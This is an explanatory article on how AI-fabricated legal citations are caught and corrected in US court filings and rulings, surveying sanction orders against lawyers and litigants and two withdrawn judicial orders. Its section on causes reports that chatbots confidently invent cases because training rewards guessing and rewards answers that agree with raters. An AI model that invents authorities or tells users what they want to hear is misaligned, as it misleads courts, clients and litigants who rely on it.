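# How AI errors are corrected when judges and agencies make them and when lawyers and litigants do

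## What separates an error in a filing from an error in a ruling

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT write fluent text, including legal text, and some of it is false. A hallucination is false content that an AI system presents as fact. In law, the best-known hallucinations involve citations, because legal arguments rest on earlier decisions and a chatbot asked for a supporting decision may supply one that no court made. A fabricated citation is a reference to an authority that does not exist or a quotation that does not appear in its source, whether a person or an AI system produced it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) note in *Who Checks the Citations?* that people also invented citations before language models, but rarely.

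These inventions turn up both in filings, the documents that a party or its lawyer submits to a court or agency, and in rulings (or orders), the decisions of a judge or tribunal that bind the parties. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on language models and missing legal authority, counts judges' own orders among the documented cases. The same false sentence has very different consequences in a filing and in a ruling. The rules that follow are those of the US federal courts, though most states have similar procedures (Elias, Muller and colleagues, *Rules and Laws for Civil Actions*, 2025).

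### Why language models invent citations

A language model learns the statistical patterns of a large body of text and generates new text that fits them. This works well for spelling but badly for arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which can't be inferred from patterns. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved a version of this. It showed that a model's error rate in producing valid statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting valid statements from false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

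A case citation has a regular form (two names, a volume of law reports, a page, a court and a year), so a model reproduces the form correctly. But the pairing of names with a volume and page is as arbitrary as a person's birthday, and for an obscure decision it may appear in the training text only once or not at all.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but developers mostly score models on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". Guessing is therefore always the better strategy, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why confident guesses survive. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists training on human ratings as a further cause, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. This is especially relevant to lawyers, since a lawyer who asks for cases that favour the client has already indicated which answer they want.

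Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-3.5 models invented around a quarter of theirs. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These percentages are dated, because newer models have since replaced all of these. They are also a lower bound on citation errors, because the study counted only citations that matched no case or had the wrong case name. Research tools that search a legal database before answering do better but still return some wrong answers, according to earlier tests that *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) reviews.

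Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, make the stronger claim that fabrication begins at a calculable point after a run of correct text, so a lawyer who checks the first few paragraphs gains false confidence. Their calculation uses one simplified component of a model and a few hand-picked numbers to represent "correct law" and "falsehood". It illustrates how a sudden switch could happen, but it is weak evidence that real systems fail this way. The practical advice to check every citation, including the late ones, doesn't depend on it.

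### The forms an error can take

The simplest error is a wholly invented case. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 federal case in New York, a passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented, as the lawyers eventually admitted. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a volume, page, court and year. Anyone with a legal database can look up such a case, although Liu and colleagues point out that confirming that a case does not exist can be time-consuming. Some citations pair a plausible name with another decision's reference number, so a quick search does return a result.

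Some errors can be caught only by reading the cited source. One is a false quotation, which attributes invented words to a real decision. Liu and colleagues give the example of a plaintiff who quoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a Supreme Court decision, for a sentence it does not contain. A misdescription of a real case is even harder to catch. In another of their examples, a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision for a defamation rule that the decision does not address. The wording alone does not prove AI use in either example. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* treats misdescription as the subtler defect because the source exists but does not support the claim. It extends the point to sources of the wrong rank, such as a dissenting opinion or an agency's list of frequently asked questions cited for a claim that needs a controlling statute.

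AI can also invent parties and facts. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) describes how Judge Julien Xavier Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion that attributed to the defendants statements they had not made. Neals later traced the errors to an intern's use of ChatGPT. Invented facts can be caught only by checking the case file, not a legal database, and the parties know that file best.

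### An invented case in a brief

*Varghese* shows what usually happens. Roberto Mata sued an airline about two and a half years after his injury, but the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airlines' liability, allows only two years. When the airline asked the court to dismiss the case, his lawyers filed a brief citing *Varghese*, which supposedly held that a court could pause the two-year limit.

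At that moment nobody's rights had changed. A brief is a request, and the other side gets to answer it. The airline stood to lose if *Varghese* was good law, so its lawyers had good reason to look the case up. They could not find it and told the court. The judge could also check, and before making any decision, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the opinion. Liu and colleagues observe that when advocates (lawyers, or litigants who argue for themselves) skip this checking, the work falls on opponents, law clerks and judges.

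The signer also has a personal duty. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, among other things, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the paper's legal contentions. They must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Litigants without a lawyer make the same certification, though a court may take their lack of legal advice into account.

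Either the opponent or the judge can start enforcement, and a lawyer who has just discovered a fabricated citation in their own filing has more protection if the opponent does. An opponent who wants a sanction (a penalty for misconduct in the case) must first serve the motion on the signer and wait 21 days before filing it. If the signer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent cannot file the motion. A judge can instead issue a show-cause order, which requires the signer to explain why the conduct did not break the rule. There is no grace period for this order, and a prompt correction counts in the signer's favour only when the judge chooses the penalty.

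That penalty may go no further than deterrence requires. The options listed in the drafting notes are striking the paper, a reprimand, compulsory training, a fine, and referral to the disciplinary authorities. The law firm normally shares responsibility. A client who has a lawyer does not pay a money penalty for the lawyer's errors of law.

Besides Rule 11, courts have an inherent power to punish bad faith, which the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991). Under section 1927 of Title 28 of the US Code, courts can also make lawyers pay the extra costs they cause by needlessly multiplying proceedings. Bar authorities separately enforce professional duties. According to Restrepo and colleagues, filing an unchecked citation breaches the duties of competence and diligence, and it also breaches the duty of candour once the lawyer knows or strongly suspects the citation is false and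 still stands by it. Mata's lawyers stood by theirs, and the judge sanctioned them.

Courts applying Rule 11 judge the signer's inquiry, so a fabricated citation is a violation even if the judge spots it quickly. Whether it fooled anyone may affect the size of the penalty.

### The same case in an order

Suppose instead that a law clerk or intern in the judge's office had gotten *Varghese* from a chatbot. Relying on it, the judge signs an order refusing to dismiss Mata's case because the time limit for suing was paused. Neither side had cited *Varghese*, so the airline never had a chance to answer it.

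The order takes effect at once. Under Rule 12 the airline has 14 days to answer the complaint, and it must then pay to defend a lawsuit that the treaty may well bar. Lawyers in other cases can also cite the order, though it would not bind other judges. The error is now harder to spot than it was in the brief, because anyone who looked up the order would find that it was real and would have to check the authority behind it to discover that there is none.

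Under Rule 62, reproduced in University of Iowa Libraries' *Title VII. Judgment (Rules 54-63)*, a winner must normally wait 30 days before collecting money. An injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, has no such waiting period and stays in force during an appeal unless a court suspends it.

Someone has to notice an AI error in a ruling before it can be corrected, and that is left to the losing party. The winner has no motive to check reasoning in its favor, and the judge has moved on to other cases. A loser without a lawyer often has no commercial legal database and, as Liu and colleagues report, may not know that AI can invent cases.

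The losing party usually turns first to the judge who made the mistake. Before final judgment, Rule 54(b) allows the judge to revise any order at any time, so the airline could point out that *Varghese* does not exist. After final judgment, Rule 59(e) gives a party 28 days to ask the judge to alter it. Rule 60 lets a judge correct clerical slips and, for listed reasons, relieve a party from a final judgment. "Mistake" is one of those reasons, and in *Kemp v. United States* (2022) the Supreme Court held that it covers a judge's own errors of law. But a party must file a motion on that ground within a reasonable time and no later than a year after the judgment, and filing it does not suspend the judgment. Once an appeal is under way, the judge generally cannot grant such a motion and can only indicate a willingness to do so if the higher court sends the case back.

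None of these provisions requires the judge to explain how the false citation got into the order, whereas a lawyer who receives a show-cause order over a false citation in a filing must explain how it got there.

### What an appeal can and cannot fix

The next resort is a higher court, but a party often has to wait a long time to appeal. Section 1291 of Title 28, which Open Casebook's *Appeal* reproduces, gives the courts of appeals jurisdiction over final decisions, and Section 1292 adds exceptions, including one for injunctions. The airline in the example lost only a request to dismiss, so it would ordinarily have to litigate the case to the end before it could appeal. If the order had dismissed Mata's case instead, Mata could have appealed immediately, normally with a 30-day deadline.

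How closely an appeal court reviews a ruling depends on the kind of question. It decides questions of law afresh, which is called *de novo* review. Whether a court can pause the treaty's time limit is a question of law, so the appeal court would give *Varghese* no deference. A trial judge's findings of fact stand unless they are clearly erroneous, the test in Rule 52. An invented fact should fail that test because no evidence supports it, but only if someone points the court to the place in the file where the evidence should be. Matters left to the judge's choice, such as the size of a sanction, get the most lenient standard, abuse of discretion. A ruling that relies on a false authority can fail even that standard, because the Supreme Court held in *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx* (1990), cited in the notes to Rule 11, that a ruling based on an erroneous view of the law is an abuse of discretion.

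Two doctrines, forfeiture and harmless error, can leave even an obvious error in place. Forfeiture is the loss of an argument because nobody raised it in time. A party cannot object to an invented case before seeing it, and Rule 46 protects parties who had no opportunity to object. But a party who reads the order, misses the invented case and leaves it out of the appeal brief usually loses the argument. A harmless error is a mistake that did not affect the result, so it does not undo the ruling. Rule 61 requires trial courts to disregard errors that do not affect a party's substantial rights, and section 2111 of Title 28, which appears in FindLaw's *Harmless error* (2024), imposes the same test on appeals. If real decisions also supported pausing the clock, the ruling could stand with *Varghese* still in it. Otherwise the appeal court can reverse the ruling, or vacate and remand, which cancels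 the ruling and sends the case back for a new decision.

There is a decent case for the harmless-error rule. Repeating a lawsuit to reach the same result helps nobody, and on a pure question of law the appeal court supplies the correct reasoning. The case looks weaker where the decision was a matter of judgment, because the law gave that choice to the trial judge, and a higher court can only guess how the judge would have chosen without relying on the invented authority.

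### The judge as a person

The loser cannot sue the judge for damages because judges have absolute immunity for their judicial acts, with narrow exceptions for acts outside the judicial role or wholly beyond the court's jurisdiction. Easterbrook (2007), in *In re Complaint Against a Judicial Officer*, describes a typical case in which a disappointed litigant sued the judges who had ruled against him and another judge dismissed the suit because of this immunity. Suing the government does not work either, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, the main route to damages for officials' negligence, does not cover judicial errors, as the Seventh Circuit noted in a similar matter.

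Under section 351 of Title 28, any person may complain about a judge's conduct that is "prejudicial to the effective and expeditious administration of the business of the courts". The complaint process, set out in sections 351 to 364, covers circuit, district, bankruptcy and magistrate judges but not Supreme Court justices, and the chief judge of the court reviews each complaint first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Discipline Process*. Section 352 excludes complaints "directly related to the merits of a decision or procedural ruling", and Easterbrook, then chief judge of the Seventh Circuit, wrote that a chief judge must dismiss them.

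The D.C. Circuit's *In the Matter of a Charge of Judicial Misconduct or Disability* (1998) shows how broad the exclusion is. The complainant alleged that a judge had authorised wiretaps without sufficient evidence, and the court, applying an earlier version of the statute, treated this as a claim that a ruling was wrong. A complaint that an order cites a nonexistent case looks much the same. A complaint that the judge let a chatbot make the decision might count as a complaint about conduct, but whether judges should be disciplined for that is disputed.

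### Agency decisions

Government agencies also decide individual cases, such as asylum or benefit claims, and this adjudication has its own correction path. The loser usually appeals inside the agency first. Social Security claimants go to the agency's Appeals Council, and asylum seekers go to the Board of Immigration Appeals. The next step is judicial review, in which a court examines whether the agency acted lawfully and gave adequate reasons. Social Security cases go to a district court and asylum cases go to a court of appeals.

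A court reviewing an agency's decision defers heavily to its factual findings, which stand if substantial evidence supports them. The court is stricter about the agency's reasons. Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act directs courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious", and since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) a court may uphold an agency's discretionary decision only on the grounds the agency itself gave. An appeals court can uphold a trial judge's ruling for better reasons than the judge gave, but an agency whose stated reason was an invented case generally cannot offer a new one in court. The agency's decision can still stand if the error was harmless, and a person who fails to raise a point before the agency may forfeit it.

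| | Error in a filing | Error in a ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects it | The opponent, the judge or the law clerks, usually before any decision | Usually the losing party, after the ruling takes effect |
| Who corrects it | The signer, or the judge, who can disregard or strike the paper | The same judge (Rules 54(b), 59(e), 60), then an appeal court; for agencies, an internal appeal body, then a court |
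| What happens to the text | It never binds anyone | It binds until its author withdraws it or a higher body sets it aside, and it may stand if the error was harmless |
| What happens to the person responsible | A show-cause order, possible sanctions and bar discipline | For a federal judge, immunity from suit, and no misconduct finding for a merely wrong ruling |

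## Sanction orders against lawyers and litigants

Judges usually punish advocates in public, written orders, so the correction of errors in filings is well documented. The record starts with *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty over six opinions that ChatGPT had invented. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina still listed $5,000 among the fines courts typically impose for misusing AI, though a few advocates had paid far more by then.

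### *Lnu v. Blanche*

The Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) covers every stage from the false citation to the penalty. Three people had asked the federal appeals court to review a Board of Immigration Appeals decision upholding the denial of their asylum claims. Their lawyer, Mike Singh Sethi, signed an opening brief citing two Ninth Circuit decisions that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". It also attributed sentences to two real decisions that do not contain them. The reply brief had another false quotation and cited two decisions on subjects they do not discuss.

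The government's lawyers did not point any of this out. Both sides then asked the court to decide the case without a hearing, and the court refused. William Rounds, the colleague who was to argue the case, found the two invented decisions while preparing. Without a hearing, the invented decisions would have been found only if the judges or their clerks checked the citations.

Sethi filed a motion to correct what he called "typographical errors". He proposed replacing the invented cases with two real ones with similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, but neither supports the points he had made. At the hearing Rounds suggested a copy-and-paste mistake and denied three times that anyone had used AI. Minutes later, under further questioning, he conceded that someone might have. He also revealed that an employee without a law licence had written the briefs and that no licensed lawyer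 had read the cases they cited.

The court then ordered both men to show cause why it should not sanction, suspend or disbar them. By then the judges had found five citations to nonexistent cases in two other briefs by Sethi, including "Eduardo" again. The lawyers replied that their firm prohibited AI and that they had honestly believed the typing explanation, but they now accepted that AI use by their brief writers was "probable". The evidence that the citations came from AI is this concession and the judges' inference from the nature of the errors.

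The court held that, for most of the violations, it did not matter who or what had drafted the brief. A lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false brief, because the signature attests that the signer has checked its contents. Sethi could not excuse himself by blaming his employees. It also did not help him that real decisions might have supported the same arguments, since finding and citing them was his job. A ruling that cites an invented case gets more lenient treatment, because it can be upheld under the harmless-error rule.

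The source of the errors did matter to the duty of candour. The judges inferred that both lawyers knew the typing explanation was false and had picked *Udo* and *Lai* to cover up what happened. Even after the show-cause order, Sethi corrected another of his briefs by calling the invented cases "errors", without telling the court that they did not exist. The judges wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use in their first motion.

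On 3 June 2026 the court fined Sethi and Rounds $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It required them to send the order to their clients, opponents and the presiding judge in every pending case. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether anyone used generative AI and which tool, and must certify that the cited authorities exist. The court also sent the order to the State Bar of California.

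Although the judges already knew about the false citations, they granted the clients' petition on 4 November 2025, seven months before punishing the lawyers. The decision was mainly about the agency's finding that the clients were not credible.

### How one suspension spreads

The Ninth Circuit could bar Sethi only from its own court, but his firm mostly handles immigration matters, and much of that work takes place before immigration judges and the Board of Immigration Appeals. Twelve days after the Ninth Circuit's order, disciplinary lawyers for the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security asked the Board to suspend him there too. The Board suspended him on 1 July and designated its final decision, *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), as precedent on 1 October.

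The Board's regulations require it to suspend a lawyer immediately when it receives a certified copy of a federal court's suspension order. The Board then presumes that its own discipline should match the court's. Sethi argued that he had not knowingly misled the Ninth Circuit, that he had reformed his practice and that his clients would be harmed. The Board found the claims about clients conclusory and held that he had not rebutted the presumption. It suspended him for six months from 13 June, the day the court's suspension began, so the two periods overlapped. The Board's suspension covered practice before the Board, the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security. The brief that led to the suspension had successfully challenged one of the Board's decisions.

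New York censured a lawyer after a federal judge in Texas reprimanded the lawyer for briefing errors attributed to AI, according to Law360's *New York Court Censures Attorney For AI Misuse In Texas Federal Court* (2026). Under the New York Appellate Division's *Matter of Zareh*, a lawyer in this position can argue only that there was no notice or hearing, that the proof was too weak, or that the conduct would not be misconduct in New York. The court accepted none of these defences. Later tribunals mostly adopt the first court's findings, so a lawyer has to contest the facts in that first court.

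### Fines, costs and removal

Many penalties are much lighter than a suspension. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026), a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer who had filed unchecked citations from an AI program to take a course on the subject and write procedures for her firm. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that a judge in Pennsylvania ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service over at least eight AI-generated citations, and another to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group.

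In *Lopez Mendoza v. SWI Finishing, Inc*, the California Workers' Compensation Appeals Board, a state tribunal for workplace-injury claims, fined a lawyer who had relied on ChatSOC, a chatbot that comes with a specialist treatise on workers' compensation. The trial-level judge looked up his citations in a commercial database and found no case matching one of them, while another led to a decision on a different point. The lawyer admitted that the citations came from ChatSOC, apologised, took a training course and changed his firm's rules, and the Board set the penalty at $1,000 when it could have imposed $2,500. The decision lists fines of between $1,500 and $10,000 in cases from California's appeal courts.

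His mistake was understandable, since a specialist legal tool sounds safer than ChatGPT. The Ninth Circuit cited 2024 tests in which AI research tools from Westlaw and Lexis, the main commercial legal databases, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The tests counted both invented cases and real cases that did not support the answer as hallucinations. The tools have probably improved since then.

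In March 2026, the Sixth Circuit imposed the steepest fine reported from a federal appeals court. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), a dispute over a fireworks show, two Tennessee lawyers had filed briefs with more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. The judges excluded typos and sloppy citations from that count. They fined each lawyer $15,000 and ordered the two to pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). The court did not expressly find that AI had produced the citations. Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* reports fees of $26,315 and notes that the opponents had reported no costs, so the order to pay double costs added nothing.

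Judges also remove lawyers from cases. The Sixth Circuit took an appointed defence lawyer off a criminal appeal and refused to pay him after he admitted filing AI-drafted briefs without properly checking them, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute barred a California lawyer from the case over fictitious citations in three filings and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a judge who removed lawyers from a case after learning that both sides were using AI to argue it.

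### When the client loses the case

The harshest sanction ends the case, which penalizes the client for the lawyer's conduct. New York federal judge Katherine Polk Failla imposed it in February 2026 after lawyer Steven Feldman responded to requests to correct his filings with new filings that also contained fake citations, according to Ars Technica's *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026). Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that, in what appears to be the same case, the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the AI use.

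In Oregon, a woman sued her brothers for $12 million over control of the family winery. Her lawyers filed three briefs with 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. After the brothers' lawyers pointed out the errors, her lead lawyer removed the false material and refiled, which the judge called an attempted cover-up. The judge dismissed the case with prejudice, so she cannot bring it again, and imposed about $110,000 in fines and fees on her two lawyers, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

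The judge held the client partly responsible, so the dismissal looks less unfair than it would for a client who knew nothing. The brothers had said that she had probably used AI to draft the briefs. Nobody admitted using AI to draft them, but neither she nor her lead lawyer offered any evidence against the brothers' claim, and the judge treated their silence as support for it. The client told a local newspaper that she planned to appeal.

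### Litigants without lawyers

Litigants without a lawyer bear any sanction themselves. *Obembe v. Droisys, Inc* (2025) is a case from OCAHO, a Justice Department tribunal that hears certain immigration-related employment complaints. Damilola Obembe, who represented herself, cited a regulation that does not exist and a quotation that is not in the tribunal's practice manual. On 16 July 2025 the judge warned her that sanctions were possible. The next day she called the regulation a clerical mistake and filed a motion with five more citations that were invented or clearly misdescribed.

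The judge issued a show-cause order on 21 July. Obembe answered that she had relied on publicly available AI tools, had no access to commercial databases and was undergoing medical treatment. On 29 July, 13 days after the warning, the judge dismissed her complaint with prejudice. The judge pointed out that the tribunal's regulations and precedents are free on its website and that Obembe had received the links. Obembe then had 60 days to challenge the dismissal in a court of appeals.

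Obembe lost her whole claim without a ruling on its merits. The dismissal is easier to defend because it followed a clear warning, but it is still hard to reconcile with *Lnu*, where two professionals who repeatedly misled a court were suspended for six months and their clients kept their win.

Other courts have been more lenient. The California tribunal's list includes *Sheerer v. Panas* (2026), which established that judges can sanction unrepresented litigants for AI-generated false citations, though the court did not sanction the litigant in that case. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which the judges fined a lawyer $5,000 for hallucinated citations and fined the lawyer and the client another $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal.

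Some courts now spell out the duty to check AI output. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's judges require lawyers and unrepresented filers to verify every citation, authority and piece of evidence that a generative AI tool produces, and threaten case-ending sanctions. Obembe's tribunal and the Ninth Circuit also leave the checking to the filer. The tribunal neither bans AI nor requires filers to disclose it, and the Ninth Circuit's rules don't regulate how a filing is written, relying instead on the signature.

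### Government lawyers

In 2026, judges found false citations in several filings by government lawyers, and the consequences varied widely. The best documented case is *Fivehouse*, in which Rudy Renfer, a lawyer at the federal prosecutor's office in eastern North Carolina, defended the Defense Department in a lawsuit over drug coverage. His brief attributed invented quotations and holdings to real appeals court decisions, and the plaintiff, Derence Fivehouse, pointed this out in reply. Renfer told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. He did not mention AI in that explanation or in the statement he read under oath at the show-cause hearing. He admitted using it only when Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers went through the false passages with him.

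Renfer said he had panicked on 22 December 2025 after saving another document over his draft. Judge Numbers noted that the brief was not due until 30 December and did not believe him. He used the court's inherent power to punish abuse rather than Rule 11, because the legal arguments were valid even though the quotations were not. He concluded that Renfer had acted knowingly but limited the sanction to a public reprimand. Renfer had already lost his job, which Numbers considered a heavier burden than the usual fines.

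In November 2026, after the reprimand, the Justice Department's ethics office published an anonymised summary of a case matching Renfer's, in which a lawyer had broken conduct rules "knowingly and intentionally". The office referred the matter to a unit that can recommend action by state bars, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026).

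In New Orleans, two city lawyers filed a motion with nine invented citations in a civil rights case against the city and its police. Judge Carl Barbier discovered the fake citations and ordered the lawyers to appear. The junior lawyer admitted that he had used ChatGPT and had not read the cases. Barbier fined him $250 and his supervisor $1,000, and both lawyers resigned, according to ABA Journal's *2 government attorneys resign over use of fake AI citations*. Newser's *Judge Blasts DA Over AI 'Hallucinations' in Filing* (2026) reports that a Wisconsin judge sanctioned a district attorney by throwing out a filing that cited invented cases and did not disclose that AI had been used.

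A Michigan judge, Hala Jarbou, imposed no sanction when the government cited an apparently nonexistent case to oppose an immigration detainee's petition. Law & Crime's *'Nonexistent case law'* identifies the petitioner as Izzeddin Ahmed Abdulghaffar Daghra. An immigration judge had granted him bond, but the government's appeal automatically put it on hold, so he remained in detention. The government cited "Taylor v. Hott" for the claim that courts cannot second-guess such decisions. Jarbou could find no such Sixth Circuit case, and the page reference led to a decision about commercial arbitration. The judge wrote that AI had "likely" produced the citation, though nobody confirmed it. The order, quoted in Techdirt's *DOJ Now Citing Fake AI-Generated Cases To Keep ICE Detainees Locked Up* (2026), warned the government. The hold on the bond had meanwhile expired, so Jarbou dismissed the petition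 as moot.

A Minnesota judge criticised the government in a 69-page injunction over detention conditions because its lawyers had twice cited a real decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Rounds*, for propositions it does not contain, according to Raw Story's *Legal experts taken aback as judge catches ICE lawyers citing non-existent cases*. Nobody established that AI was involved.

### Errors nobody caught

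In most of these cases, someone caught the false citation before a judge relied on it, which is the main strength of this way of correcting errors. The penalty can come much later. The Fourth Circuit (2026) publicly admonished a lawyer in March for citing nonexistent cases in an appeal it had decided ten months earlier. A Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers for a brief filed the year before, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

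Sanction orders record only the errors that somebody noticed. Misdescriptions of real cases are the easiest to miss, and the Ninth Circuit suspects they may therefore be the greater danger in the long run. Judges do catch some of them. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, another immigration appeal, they found two dozen fabricated quotations in an opening brief and seven cases wrongly presented as the circuit's own precedent. But the published record probably still over-represents the crudest errors.

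In *Fivehouse*, Numbers asked what would have happened if nobody had noticed. He wrote that some judges lack the time to check every citation and some clients cannot afford a lawyer who will. *Lnu* suggests that lack of money is not the only reason errors get missed, because the opponent there was the Justice Department. Judges have also signed orders containing fabricated citations from lawyers' drafts, and penalizing the lawyer does not by itself undo such an order.

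It is also unclear whether sanctions deter. After three years of publicity, more than 220 cases reached the federal courts in the first three months of 2026, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* counts at least $145,000 in sanctions across US courts in the same quarter, nearly $140,000 of it from the Oregon and Sixth Circuit cases. The tally is surely incomplete, and it includes the Oregon penalties although the judge's opinion dates from December. Still, it suggests that most people who file fabricated citations pay little or nothing.

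Numbers issued only a reprimand, but concluded that courts will have to impose harsher punishments. His argument has some merit, since a $1,000 fine may be less than a lawyer saves by skipping the checks. But Feldman and Obembe repeated the conduct while a judge was already watching them, and a larger fine on somebody else probably would not have stopped either. The rising number of cases does not prove that sanctions fail, because it would also rise if more people drafted with AI or if opponents and clerks checked more carefully. Testing deterrence would require knowing what share of AI-drafted filings contain fabricated citations before and after a court raises its penalties, which cannot be determined from sanction orders.

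## Rulings that judges withdrew

False content in rulings usually leaves less of a record than sanction orders do, but two US federal cases from the summer of 2025 are well documented. In both, the judge withdrew the ruling on 23 July, a day after lawyers complained about it. Neither judge explained the errors until a senator asked about them that October. Their replies are the main evidence that AI was involved.

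### The CorMedix opinion

CorMedix is a New Jersey company that makes a solution for preventing catheter infections. Its shareholders sued it for fraud, alleging that its executives had misled them about the prospects of approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Xavier Neals denied the company's request to dismiss the suit. Most of the errors in his opinion concerned scienter, the legal term for knowing or reckless deceit. This was a central issue, because a shareholder suit of this kind fails at the outset unless the alleged facts strongly suggest scienter.

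Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, listed the errors in a letter to Neals on 22 July. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that Neals had misstated the outcomes of three cases. He cited *Dang v. Amarin* as accepting the argument that executives must have known about problems with a core product, but that court had rejected the argument and dismissed the shareholder suit. He cited *In re Intelligroup* for the idea that executives made misleading statements by signing certifications they knew to be false, but that court had declined to infer that they knew. For a pension fund's suit against Verizon, he probably gave the wrong court and year, and he described a discussion of internal emails that the decision does not contain. The companies had won all three cases, and each mistake helped the CorMedix shareholders.

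Lichtman also listed five quotations that do not appear in the decisions Neals cited for them. Neals had attributed two more quotations to the defendants, including a claim by the chief executive that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". Nobody had alleged that they made either statement. The error was especially serious because the lawsuit was about what the company had told its investors.

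Lichtman stated in his letter that he was not asking for reconsideration. He wrote so that Neals could consider "whether amendment or any other action should be taken", according to *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that reproduces part of the letter. Neals withdrew the opinion and the accompanying order the next day. He wrote that they "were entered in error" and told the clerk to remove them from the docket, the court's public list of documents in a case.

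On 19 August, Neals (2025) issued a 60-page replacement, again refusing to dismiss the suit. In a footnote on the tenth page, he wrote that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" in June. The footnote does not mention the false quotations or AI.

By the time Neals withdrew the June opinion, shareholders suing another drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, in the same federal district had cited it as new support for their suit. Earlier in July, defense lawyers in that case had complained that the opinion contained "pervasive and material inaccuracies", according to Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes*. The shareholders' lawyers then said they would withdraw the citation. The errors therefore came to light partly because lawyers in a different lawsuit were checking an opinion cited against their client. Withdrawing an opinion does not correct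 briefs in other cases that cite it, so someone still has to find those briefs.

### The Mississippi restraining order

In June 2025 teachers, students, parents and organisations sued to stop House Bill 1193, a new Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which blocked the law until the court could consider the matter more fully.

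Many of the errors in this order concerned the facts of the case. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), Wingate named as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations that had never been parties to the lawsuit. They included the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). Wingate also named as defendants two officials whom nobody had sued in those roles. He relied on declarations (sworn written statements) from four people who do not appear in the record, and he wrote, with no evidence, that three universities had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law. He quoted the law as containing four phrases that are not in its text, including "critical race theory"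 and "institutional bias". Finding these errors requires checking the order against the complaint, the statute and the case file, because searching a legal database for the cited cases would not reveal them.

The parties found the errors within two days. Corder (2025), in *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law*, reports that both sides noticed them and that the state attorney general's office consulted the plaintiffs before filing a motion on 22 July to clarify or correct the order. The plaintiffs did not oppose the motion even though the order was in their favour, perhaps because it named the wrong plaintiffs and so may have been of little use to them.

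Wingate granted the motion on 23 July with a docket entry that included the words "NO FURTHER WRITTEN ORDER SHALL FOLLOW". He removed the original order and posted a replacement that still blocked the law. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that the replacement had a filing stamp of 20 July, although Wingate signed and dated it 22 July. The docket entry recorded the switch, but the replacement had no note that its text had changed.

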